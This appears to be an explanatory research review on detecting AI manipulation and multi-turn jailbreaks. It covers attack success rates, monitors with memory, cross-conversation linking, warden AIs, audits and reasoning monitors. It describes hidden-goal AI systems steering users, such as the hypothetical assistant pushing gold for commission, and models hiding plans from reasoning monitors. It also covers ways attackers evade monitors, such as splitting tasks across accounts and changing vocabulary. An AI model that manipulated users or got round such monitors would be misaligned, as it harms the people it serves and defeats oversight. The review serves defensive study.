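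The suspicion-score model gives a similar result for the book shoppers. If we treat the neutral chatbot's 10.7% as the shoppers' false-positive rate, their noticing rates correspond to a shift of about 0.48 for strong persuasion and 0.19 for subtle persuasion. The visible signal from subtle persuasion was therefore about 39% as large as the signal from strong persuasion, close to the 40% for the effect on choices. The assumption that visibility is proportional to influence holds reasonably well for these shoppers, although it did not hold for the list of tactics in the study by Akbulut and colleagues.

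Subtle persuasion can benefit a seller that talks to many people, even if each conversation becomes less effective and less detectable to the same degree. Suppose an auditor could add up graded suspicion scores from every shopper. At a 1% false-positive rate, the auditor would need about 39 shoppers for a 75% chance of catching strong persuasion and about 250 for the same chance of catching subtle persuasion. By then, the strong chatbot would have won about 13 extra sponsored choices and the subtle one about 35.

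Neither experiment tested lookahead. Both chatbots were following a written instruction to conceal their aims, and the book shoppers had only one session. An agent that planned several turns ahead might keep more of its influence without arousing more suspicion, for instance by deciding early which alternatives to neglect and spreading that neglect over several messages.

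## Spotting harmful intent spread over many turns: evidence from attacks on chatbots

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a chatbot to give help that it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks are a single message, while others are spread over a conversation in which most messages look harmless. Here the user is manipulating the model, the reverse of Maria's case. Researchers can run thousands of these attacks, usually with another language model as the attacker, and check whether each one worked. This gives them plenty of labelled conversations for training and testing detectors.

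### Does planning make the attacks work?

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five published attack methods on 159 harmful requests. In their original settings, the methods could send the target up to 50 messages, and some could start again after a failure. Limiting every method to 10 messages with no restarts lowered one method's success rate on GPT-5 from 57% to 32% and another's from 81% to 46%, although a third stayed at about 24%. Some of the methods' apparent skill therefore came from making more attempts.

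The success rates of some methods depended even more on the definition of success. One method succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o according to its own AI judge, but on only 18% when three judges had to agree.

The table shows the results with the limit on messages and all three judges.

| How the method writes its messages | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, in response to the target | 60%, 67% | 25%, 18% |
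| As a complete sequence beforehand | 18%, 20%, 45% | 8%, 11%, 11% |

The methods that reacted to the target did better than those that prepared a whole conversation in advance. The two groups also differ in other ways, so Zhang and colleagues took the method that was strongest on most targets and replaced its components one at a time. Changing how it wrote messages had the largest effect, while changing its rules for revising failed messages and for deciding when to retry had moderate effects. Repeated runs of one fixed strategy, with some randomness in the wording, eventually succeeded about as often as runs that used a variety of strategies prepared in advance.

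Persistence alone doesn't explain why multi-turn attacks succeed. In *SoK*, a survey that includes its own experiments, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) report that a direct request succeeded 12% of the time on GPT-4o. Repeating the request with minor changes raised the success rate to 18%, while leading up to the request gradually over a similar number of turns raised the rate to 71%.

They also compared three versions of one attack system with the same limits on turns and retries. On GPT-4o, a version with a fixed strategy succeeded 54% of the time, one that adjusted its strategy to feedback succeeded 64% of the time, and one in which a language model planned and revised the strategy succeeded 82% of the time. The order was the same on three other models. This is better evidence that planning helps, but the more successful versions also had more planning resources, so the comparison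 doesn't separate the effect of foresight from that of extra computation or better reactions. Neither paper varied how many future turns the attacker considered.

An attack may not need multiple turns. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim et al., 2025) found that the content of multi-turn attacks often worked as well or better in a single prompt, at least on models that are now old. In *MultiBreak* (2026), by contrast, the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single prompts grew with the number of turns, though the single prompts came from a different attack tool. According to *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), protection against one kind of attack does not guarantee protection against the other.

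### How much a monitor has to see

Li and colleagues call the amount of an interaction that a monitor can inspect its "observation scope". They argue that how an attacker organises an attack determines the scope a monitor needs to identify the intent. Some attacks are recognisable from one message. Attacks that build up gradually usually require the whole conversation, and attacks that split a task across separate conversations require a monitor that can link them.

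A monitor checking Maria's assistant would need to see the whole first conversation to catch the misleading remark about the guarantee, but it would have to link chats across a month to catch scattered remarks about gold.

A detector with a wider scope has more evidence, but still has to recognise that evidence. Li and colleagues tested only attacks within a single conversation, so their conclusions about linking conversations come from analysing how such attacks work.

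### A monitor with a memory

A conversation-level monitor can reread the whole transcript after every message, but this becomes slow and expensive as the conversation grows. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe a monitor that keeps a summary of fixed size instead. When a user sends a message, it goes through these steps:

1. A small language model converts the message into 1,024 numbers, giving more weight to words that are relevant to safety rules.
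2. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, uses these numbers to update its memory of the conversation. The memory consists of 2,048 numbers.
3. A classifier uses both the updated memory and the new message to estimate the probability that the user is attempting a jailbreak.
4. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

The network updates each number in its memory with the formula

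new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × candidate value

The candidate value depends on both the new message and the old memory, so the same question can have a different effect depending on what came before it. The network also computes z, a number between 0 and 1, for each message. If the old value is 0.2, the candidate is 0.8 and z is 0.25, the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. If z is 0, the message leaves that part of the memory unchanged. The classifier also receives the message itself, so a blatant request reaches it even if the memory doesn't record it.

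The researchers trained the system on 437,058 conversations, about 20% of them malicious, and tested it on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. The false-positive rates in the table follow from the precision and recall they report.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Average turns before alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 3.5% | 4.2 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 5.0% | 5.8 |
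| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 57% | 3.1% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 55% | 3.4% | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | 5.9% | 6.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | 36% | 1.8% | 3.1 |

DeepContext caught many more attacks than Granite Guardian or GPT-5-nano at a similar false-positive rate. But only Llama Prompt Guard, a small classifier with no memory, is close to a per-message monitor here. The other four had the same scores as in a test where they were given the last five turns.

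When these four received the whole conversation instead, three did worse and one did no better. Llama Guard's F1 score fell from 0.51 to 0.42. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that harmless early messages diluted the signs of an attack, much as they can when a monitor adds up suspicion scores.

More capable models may be harder to distract. In Hu, Salih and colleagues' *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored an F1 of about 0.87 on a different set of 14,038 conversations. The researchers' own detector scored 0.94, with 92% recall and 96% precision. But it processes only the latest 24 turns, so it would miss the beginning of a longer conversation.

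Both detectors come from researchers at security companies, and DeepContext's test was fairly small. The attacks in that test were also longer than the harmless conversations (medians of seven and four turns), so a system with a memory could have scored somewhat better just by using length as a cue.

### How early the alarm comes

An alarm is much less useful once the chatbot has given the harmful help, and DeepContext's average of 4.2 turns to detection does not show how often it raised the alarm before then. A low average can also make a weak detector look better than it is. Qwen3Guard averaged only 3.1 turns, but it missed nearly two thirds of the attacks, and the ones it caught were probably the most obvious.

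*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many turns separated a detector's alarm from the chatbot's first harmful answer. Its monitor reads the chatbot's internal activity and keeps a running total of how far each turn's risk exceeds the normal level. On three sets of attacks, the alarm came an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the chatbot complied, with false-positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. Five detectors that judged each turn separately raised the alarm, on average, after the harmful answer, and they had more false positives.

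Much of this early warning came from lookahead by the monitor. When the running total is high but inconclusive, the monitor simulates eight three-turn continuations in which the user attacks and eight in which the user is harmless. It raises the alarm if the risk rises much more in the attack simulations. This shows that the chatbot is close to complying with an attack, but it doesn't necessarily show that the user intends one, because a curious user could bring the chatbot to the same point by accident.

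The first few turns may contain little evidence. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to predict from the course of a conversation whether an attack would succeed. They measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen successful attack would receive a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing would give 0.5. Their first result was 0.99, but mainly because the conversations differed in length. Failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones took 3.3 turns on average.

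When the researchers used only the first six turns of conversations at least that long, accuracy fell to 0.70 at best. With only two turns, it was 0.61. Given four turns, Llama Guard 4 did no better than guessing. The study covered one type of attack and no harmless conversations, so it cannot show how well the method would distinguish attackers from ordinary users.

A monitor's operator also has to decide how much evidence justifies an alarm. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) offers a way to set this threshold so that the monitor stops a chosen share of attacks in time. To stop at least a share γ of new attacks, the monitor must stop at least (n + 1) × γ of a set of *n* known attacks. With 99 known attacks and a target of 90%, it must stop at least 90 of them.

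The guarantee holds only if new attacks resemble the known ones, and they may not once attackers adapt to the monitor. It also does not cover false alarms.

### Linking separate conversations

Attackers can avoid a conversation-level monitor by dividing a task among several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against this in cybersecurity exercises. One AI system divided each exercise into tasks that looked like ordinary engineering work and gave them to other AI agents in separate conversations. The researchers mixed these conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones.

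Their monitor first gives each conversation a suspicion score and groups it with similar conversations from other accounts. If a conversation looks suspicious, or enough moderate suspicion builds up in its group, a language model checks the most suspicious conversations together for signs that they belong to an attack. Most requests never reach this step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

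With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the cross-conversation monitor achieved 85.0% recall at a false-positive rate of 4.30%. A standard monitor, which sees one conversation at a time, needed a false-positive rate of 9.01% to reach 85% recall. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, recall was 65.8% for the cross-conversation monitor and 55% for the standard one. The paper itself compares the 85.0% figure with 68.3% recall for the standard monitor, but this is less informative because it does not clearly state the false-positive rate for the 68.3% figure.

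Recall here is the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request, so an attack could count as caught even after much of the work was done. The monitor's advantage also shrank as harmless traffic grew.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor. They found that changing vocabulary could make related conversations look unrelated, so the researchers revised the system. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar attempts across accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other conversations. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early on but did not keep rising.

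### When harmful conversations are rare

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful conversations are rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has 85% recall and a false-positive rate of 4.30%. The prevalence is invented, and the example treats every attack as one conversation. Among a million conversations:

- 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 85 of them.
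- 999,900 are harmless, and the monitor flags about 43,000 of them.

Only about 1 alarm in 500 is correct. In general, if *p* is the share of harmful conversations, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

pR ÷ [pR + (1 − p)F]

A standard monitor with the same recall and a false-positive rate of 9.01% would raise about 90,000 false alarms. Linking conversations removes more than half of these but still leaves far too many to treat each alarm as proof of an attack. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 3,600 hours to check the remaining ones.

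In DeepContext's test, 86% of alarms were correct, but about one conversation in five was an attack. By the same calculation, if 1 conversation in 10,000 were an attack and the recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, only about 1 alarm in 400 would be correct.

For half of the alarms to be correct at 85% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0085%, roughly 500 times lower than 4.30%. A second monitor that rechecks each alarm could help. If it confirmed 90% of the attacks the first monitor caught and 1% of the false alarms, about 77 attacks and 430 false alarms would remain, so about 15% of alarms would be correct. This assumes that the two monitors' mistakes are unrelated. If both tended to flag the same harmless conversations, the second would remove fewer false alarms.

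### What does not carry over to people

A jailbreak succeeds when the chatbot gives an answer it should have refused. AI judges disagree about some answers, as they did in *MT-JailBench*, but they have a forbidden result to look for. Manipulating a person often produces no such result. Maria is free to buy gold, so her purchase alone would not show whether anyone had manipulated her.

Attackers can also start again with a chatbot that has no memory of the last attempt, and some methods go back to an earlier point in the conversation when the chatbot refuses. A person remembers a failed attempt and may become harder to persuade, as quiz takers did after Claude argued for answers they knew were wrong. High success rates against chatbots are therefore poor evidence of how well the same methods would work on people.

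The signals these detectors rely on may also be missing in Maria's case. DeepContext looks for malicious intent in the user's messages, whereas a monitor protecting Maria would have to look for it in the assistant's. SafeDream reads the target's internal activity, which is impossible when the target is a person. A jailbreak eventually has to approach a forbidden subject, but Maria's assistant can go from tax help to a recommendation without leaving ordinary topics.

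The base rate could also be much higher. The example assumed that attackers were a tiny minority of users, but a manipulative assistant might manipulate every customer. If Maria's assistant steered all its customers towards gold, nearly all its conversations about savings would be harmful. Even a monitor with many false positives could then reveal the problem, because it would flag that assistant's conversations far more often than an honest assistant's.

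## Monitoring for manipulation of people

A manipulative sentence can be identical to honest advice, unlike the forbidden help that a jailbreak produces. "Some careful people keep part of their savings in gold" may be honest advice to a client with 300,000 euros, most of it above the state's guarantee. Maria's assistant can send the same sentence to someone with 30,000 euros to earn a commission. The difference depends on how much the client has, which is in the conversation, and on the commission, which perhaps only the firm knows about.

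The same words can serve different strategies, so *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark of how people withhold or distort information in video clips, gives its labellers more evidence than the models it tests. The labellers use the complete source video and independent information about the facts, while the models see only the clip. A monitor of real conversations usually lacks this extra evidence too.

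### How well people agree

Several research teams have asked people to label manipulation in short dialogues. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses dialogues from film scripts. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReaMent, a dataset built from unscripted web videos. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) introduces MultiManip, a dataset of group conversations from the reality show *Survivor*.

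The table gives kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators that is 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Dataset | Dialogues | Annotators per dialogue | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip | 4,000 | 3 | 0.60 |
| ReaMent | 5,000 | 3 | 0.52 |
| MultiManip | 220 | 5 | 0.43 |

All three annotators agreed on 73% of the dialogues in MentalManip and 67% in ReaMent. On the rest, a detector that matches the majority label still differs from one trained annotator's label. Annotators who labeled *Survivor* found accusation, denial and feigned innocence particularly hard to label.

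Raters agree much more when the question is narrow. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) had two raters judge only how companion chatbots responded when a user said goodbye, for example by pressing the user to stay. On a similar scale, their agreement was between 0.91 and 1 for each of the six apps.

### How accurate the detectors are

Accuracy figures for these datasets make detectors look better than they are, because the researchers selected dialogues likely to be manipulative. Among the MentalManip dialogues on which all annotators agreed, 69% were manipulative, so a detector that flagged everything would be right 69% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo was right 66% of the time without examples and 72% with three. Without examples, it also flagged 312 of the 899 non-manipulative dialogues (35%). Wang and colleagues noticed that it tended to mistake general toxicity, such as swearing,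 for manipulation.

Gao and colleagues tested newer models on ReaMent and trained small ones for the task. The small models learned from extra practice dialogues, explanations of the correct labels and criticisms of faulty explanations, all written by a larger model. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the paper's reported results.

| Detector on ReaMent | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate |
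|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Chat, no special training | 71% | 95% | 85% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, trained for the task | 81% | 83% | 23% |

GPT-5 Chat did little better than flagging everything. The trained model is much more useful, but it flagged 23% of harmless conversations, so most of its alarms would still be false wherever manipulation is rare. Both results come from the easier dialogues, on which all three annotators agreed.

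Identifying the manipulation technique is even harder. On MultiManip, GPT-4o named the techniques correctly in at most 42% of cases. Stronger models than those tested are now available and may do better.

None of the three datasets contains a long campaign. ReaMent dialogues average fewer than four turns, and all the manipulators are people, real or fictional. The results are therefore about recognizing manipulation in a short scene, whether or not anyone planned it.

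### What the rest of the conversation adds

Gao and colleagues write that manipulative intent often becomes clear only from the dialogue as a whole, but they did not compare detectors that saw all of a dialogue with detectors that saw part of it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) reports such a comparison for AI assistants that exploit customers' vulnerabilities. A detector was 79.3% accurate when it read only the assistant's reply and 83.0% accurate when it also read the customer's message.

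The average gain is small because many replies look exploitative, or harmless, whatever the customer wrote. To isolate cases in which the customer's message matters, the researchers also replaced what the customer had disclosed with its opposite, left the assistant's reply unchanged and had two AI judges label the message and reply again. For example, stressing that gold can't go bankrupt might exploit a customer who lies awake worrying about losing her money, but not one who has said that losses don't bother her.

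The swap changed the label for 4,226 replies. A detector that saw only these replies did no better than chance, because the same words appeared with both labels. Using only the customer's message gave 59.1% accuracy. A per-message monitor that never reads the user's side of the conversation cannot reliably label such replies.

A detector can also use context by inferring what each speaker intends. Ma, Na and colleagues (2024) found in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* that a model missed fewer cases of manipulation in the MentalManip dataset when it inferred these intentions first. The method may require a capable model. When Gao and colleagues tried it with three small models on the same dataset, two missed more cases than they did without it, and the third missed the same number.

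### A second AI that advises the target

A monitor can also help the target directly instead of reporting to a company. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second AI that reads the conversation and privately advises the user. After each message from the assistant, the warden either writes a short note to the user or stays silent. It cannot block messages, talk to the assistant or see the assistant's private reasoning.

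In the main experiment, 120 people each made four decisions after talking to an AI, usually over 9 to 11 turns. Two of the four AIs, chosen at random, had a hidden goal, and the other two helped honestly. Some participants had a warden throughout and others had none. The AIs were all Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The AI got the decision that served its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

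| Decision | What the hidden-goal AI wanted | Fall in its success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points |
| File access | Access to the user's whole home folder | 39 points |
| Business pitch | A bold plan with a probably worse payoff | 38 points |
| Investment | A fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 points |

The fall in the hiring task was not statistically significant. The 65.4% also overstates the effect of manipulation, since some people would have made the wrong choice without any pressure. This doesn't affect the comparison between people with and without a warden.

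Wardens also interfered with honest advice. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it reinforced some people's wish to avoid the worst outcome and treated honest advice about average returns as suspicious.

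These two effects imply a rough break-even point. Suppose a share *a* of conversations involves a hidden goal, and every wrong decision is equally costly. A warden prevents about 35 wrong decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and causes about 8.6 per 100 honest ones. It does more good than harm if

35a > 8.6(1 − a)

which means that *a* must be more than about 20%. Maria would benefit from a warden if her assistant steers most of its customers, but a warden attached to every conversation with every chatbot could do net harm. The threshold would be lower if manipulation led to costlier mistakes than false alarms. Some false alarms in the file task cost very little, because users offered the honest assistant the specific files it needed instead of a whole folder.

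Wachowiak and colleagues then ran 14 scenarios with language models in place of the people. The hidden-goal AI succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden and 12.3% with one. When the AI was honest, adding a warden made the right decision 14.8 percentage points less common. By the same calculation, the warden breaks even when about 40% of conversations involve a hidden-goal AI.

The researchers also varied the warden in the simulations. Even wardens no more capable than the target reduced the hidden-goal AI's success rate to 13.5%, compared with 10.8% for wardens as capable as the manipulator. The manipulator's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concern than when the warden could send only a fixed warning. But the simulated targets followed a warden's advice more closely than people did, so these figures are more useful for choosing a warden than for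 estimating how well it would protect a person.

The manipulator could reason privately before each message, but the researchers did not vary its planning horizon. Their file-access task came closest to a planned sequence, because the assistant used a series of yes-or-no requests to lead the user towards giving it broad access. The warden could still object to the final request, which plainly sought more access than a website project needed. The researchers instructed the warden to look for signs such as false urgency, guilt and growing pressure, and to stay silent if its concerns were speculative, so a month of honest tax help would give it no reason to object.

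### Warnings taken from the agent's own plan

Smith and colleagues, who developed the interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, wanted to know how much warnings could help if detection were not a problem. In their experiment, 488 people in the United States sought advice from an agent on a topic such as managing money, and sent seven to ten messages. The agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a hidden incentive to steer them towards something harmful.

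Before each reply, the agent chose at most one manipulative tactic and one incentive to serve. It could not use the same incentive twice in a row, had to drop any tactic after three uses, and backed off when the user resisted. These rules spread the manipulation over the conversation, but the agent planned only its next message.

About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a warning after the agent's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged each manipulative reply. Users could open a tagged reply to see the relevant phrase, the tactic and the incentive behind it, or open a summary of the whole conversation.

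People without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points towards the agent's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points (78% less) for people with it. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3).

The warnings were accurate because the interface copied them from the agent's own plan. The researchers had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. When two of them independently labelled 100 replies, their agreement (kappa) was between 0.35 and 0.49. An AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than chance. The 78% reduction therefore estimates what nearly perfect detection could achieve, and a monitor without access to the plan would probably achieve less.

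The experiment also had no honest agent, so it cannot show how often people would reject good advice after a false warning, which was one way the wardens did harm. It cannot separate the effect of the detailed explanations from the effect of simply telling people that the chatbot might be manipulative.

Even after the warnings, users challenged the agent's motives in only 4.6% of their messages and continued without any resistance in 40.5%. The interface also reduced their trust in the agent's intentions more than their willingness to follow its advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of 150 people whose chats included an animated dog that flagged manipulative replies, similarly suggests that recognising manipulation and resisting it do not always go together. A monitor's recall alone is therefore a poor measure of how well it protects people.

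### Comparing a chatbot with another version

An auditor can look for manipulation without judging anyone's intent in a single conversation. A comparison audit tests whether a chatbot leans in one direction more than it used to, or more than a similar chatbot does:

1. The auditor writes a fixed set of prompts, including ordinary questions that give the chatbot an opening to raise the topic.
2. The auditor sends each prompt many times, from new accounts, to both versions of the chatbot.
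3. People or an AI judge score the replies without knowing which version wrote them.
4. The auditor tests whether the scores differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose an unmodified assistant mentions gold in 2% of its answers about savings, and a hidden instruction raises this to 11%, the share of openings in which the stealth chatbot brought up basic income during the eight-week experiment. With 200 answers from each version, the auditor would expect about 4 mentions from the unmodified assistant and 22 from the modified one. The difference is about 3.7 times its standard error, so chance would rarely produce it, and the auditor could detect it even if no single remark looked suspicious.

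The method works well here because a standing instruction affects every user. If the assistant pushed gold to only 2% of users, the overall share of answers mentioning it would rise from 2% to just 2.18%, and the auditor would need about 170,000 answers from each version for equally strong evidence. If the assistant made a plan for Maria from a month of conversations with her, new accounts might never trigger it. An auditor could instead create invented users with long histories and change one detail, such as their savings or fears, to see whether the advice changes in a suspicious way.

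An auditor can miss even a standing instruction by measuring the wrong thing. The stealth chatbot argued against each user's existing view, praising basic income to opponents and criticising it to supporters, so an average over all users could show no lean. Counting how often the topic came up, or comparing replies to supporters and opponents, would work better.

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) measured how much persuasion an auditor should expect in conversations where nobody has asked for any. It simulated conversations with five models about marketing, politics, mental health and requests for simple explanations, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the replies for 40 persuasion techniques. Gemini found at least one technique in all but three of the 7,657 model replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the same questions on Reddit.

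Most uses of persuasive techniques in the models' replies were not manipulative. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of replies, and a reply that contains a technique would not necessarily persuade anyone. A monitor that flagged every persuasive technique would flag practically everything a chatbot writes.

The mix of techniques is more informative. When the researchers instructed the models to be persuasive, framing (presenting something in a way that favors one view of it) became 18.4 points more common, and encouragement to reflect fell from about 21% of replies to 3.7%. If replies were independent, 100 from each version would usually be enough to detect a change as large as this fall. Stealth persuasion would presumably change the mix less.

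Models also differ in their usual style. GPT-5 used framing more than the others, while Qwen3 relied more on positive emotion and affirmation. An auditor who compared the two might mistake a difference in style for a hidden aim. It is best to compare a model with the same model without the instruction, but an outside auditor may not have access to that version.

Comparing companies can still show how much manipulation is avoidable. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of users' goodbyes, Replika to 31% and Flourish, a wellness app, to none. The test covers one predictable moment in a conversation, and a chatbot can learn to reply this way without planning far ahead.

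### Reading private reasoning

A monitor that reads an agent's private reasoning could detect a plan before the agent has carried out any of it. If Maria's assistant wrote "build trust with the tax return, then recommend the dealer", the monitor could flag the plan in the first week, when every visible message was honest.

There is some evidence that a model's private reasoning is useful for monitoring. The DISARM interface relied on it, but only because the researchers had instructed the agent to write down its tactic first. In the repeated games that Shi and colleagues studied, models often wrote in private that they would break their word, but they also broke some announcements without having written a plan to do so. Monitoring private reasoning can therefore catch lies that a model plans in writing but miss those that arise later.

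People can often agree on whether written reasoning is deceptive. For *DECOR* (2026), two experts labelled DeepSeek-R1's private thoughts and visible replies in 600 scenarios. Their agreement on the thoughts, measured by kappa, was above 0.86 in scenarios about the economy, entertainment and healthcare, but 0.68 in education. Their agreement was not consistently higher on thoughts than on replies. Kappa doesn't show whether the thoughts fully explain the model's replies.

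A model's written reasoning may be incomplete, because a model can be influenced by something it never mentions there. Training can also make a manipulative sequence habitual, so that the model carries it out without writing a plan. If developers penalise a model for writing down manipulative plans, it may learn to omit them while still manipulating people. Some manipulative systems, like the stealth chatbot's default model, will produce no written reasoning.

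A developer can usually read its model's private reasoning, but a warden that works for the user may see only the conversation. If the firm that runs Maria's assistant wrote the manipulative instruction itself, it has little reason to report what it finds. A suspicious plan in the reasoning is strong grounds for investigation, though finding none is only weak evidence that the assistant has no hidden aim.

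### What developers' tests cover

Developers' published tests of manipulation and persuasion mostly involve short interactions. Google DeepMind's large study, by Akbulut and colleagues, measured how people's beliefs and choices changed after a conversation with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's "Make Me Say" may take many turns, but the target is another AI and the game ends with the conversation. In Anthropic's 2024 test of persuasiveness, people read single written arguments.

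No developer appears to have published a manipulation test that follows the same people through weeks of separate conversations. A model could pass all three of these tests and still be able to build a person's trust over a month before making a harmful request. Academic benchmarks often have the same gap. *CogManip* (2026) compares 13 models on 15 manipulation strategies in 13,000 simulated dialogues, but each dialogue lasts only four turns.

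Longer tests are feasible, as the eight-week stealth experiment showed, but they cost more and expose participants to influence for longer. Developers could start with simulated users who return every day. They would then need to check the results with people, because simulated users often respond differently.

### The cost to privacy

Monitors that could detect a patient manipulator have to keep more private information than other monitors do. A per-message monitor can discard each message after checking it, but one that links a month of Maria's chats has to keep some record of her tax return, her savings and her fear of losing them. If it also links her conversations with those of other customers, it stores more people's private information together.

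A record of a user's private conversations could itself help a manipulator. Wachowiak and colleagues gave some of their hidden-goal AIs a short profile of the user's personality and knowledge. The profile did not significantly raise the AIs' success rate, but the estimates were imprecise, ranging from a fall of 18.8 points in one task to a rise of 20.1 in another. A month of private conversations would contain much more information than that profile did.

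Comparison audits avoid most of this problem because they can use invented customers. So it makes sense to use them first for standing instructions, and to store real conversations only where there is specific reason to suspect a targeted plan. A monitor could also store suspicion scores instead of full transcripts, but it then couldn't recheck an early message when a later one changed its meaning.

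Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running the warden on a model under the user's own control. In their simulations, Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on many personal computers, had one of the best balances between protection and false alarms. Maria could then keep the record of her conversations on her own device. But her warden could not detect that the same assistant was recommending the same dealer to thousands of other customers unless those customers agreed to share some of their results.
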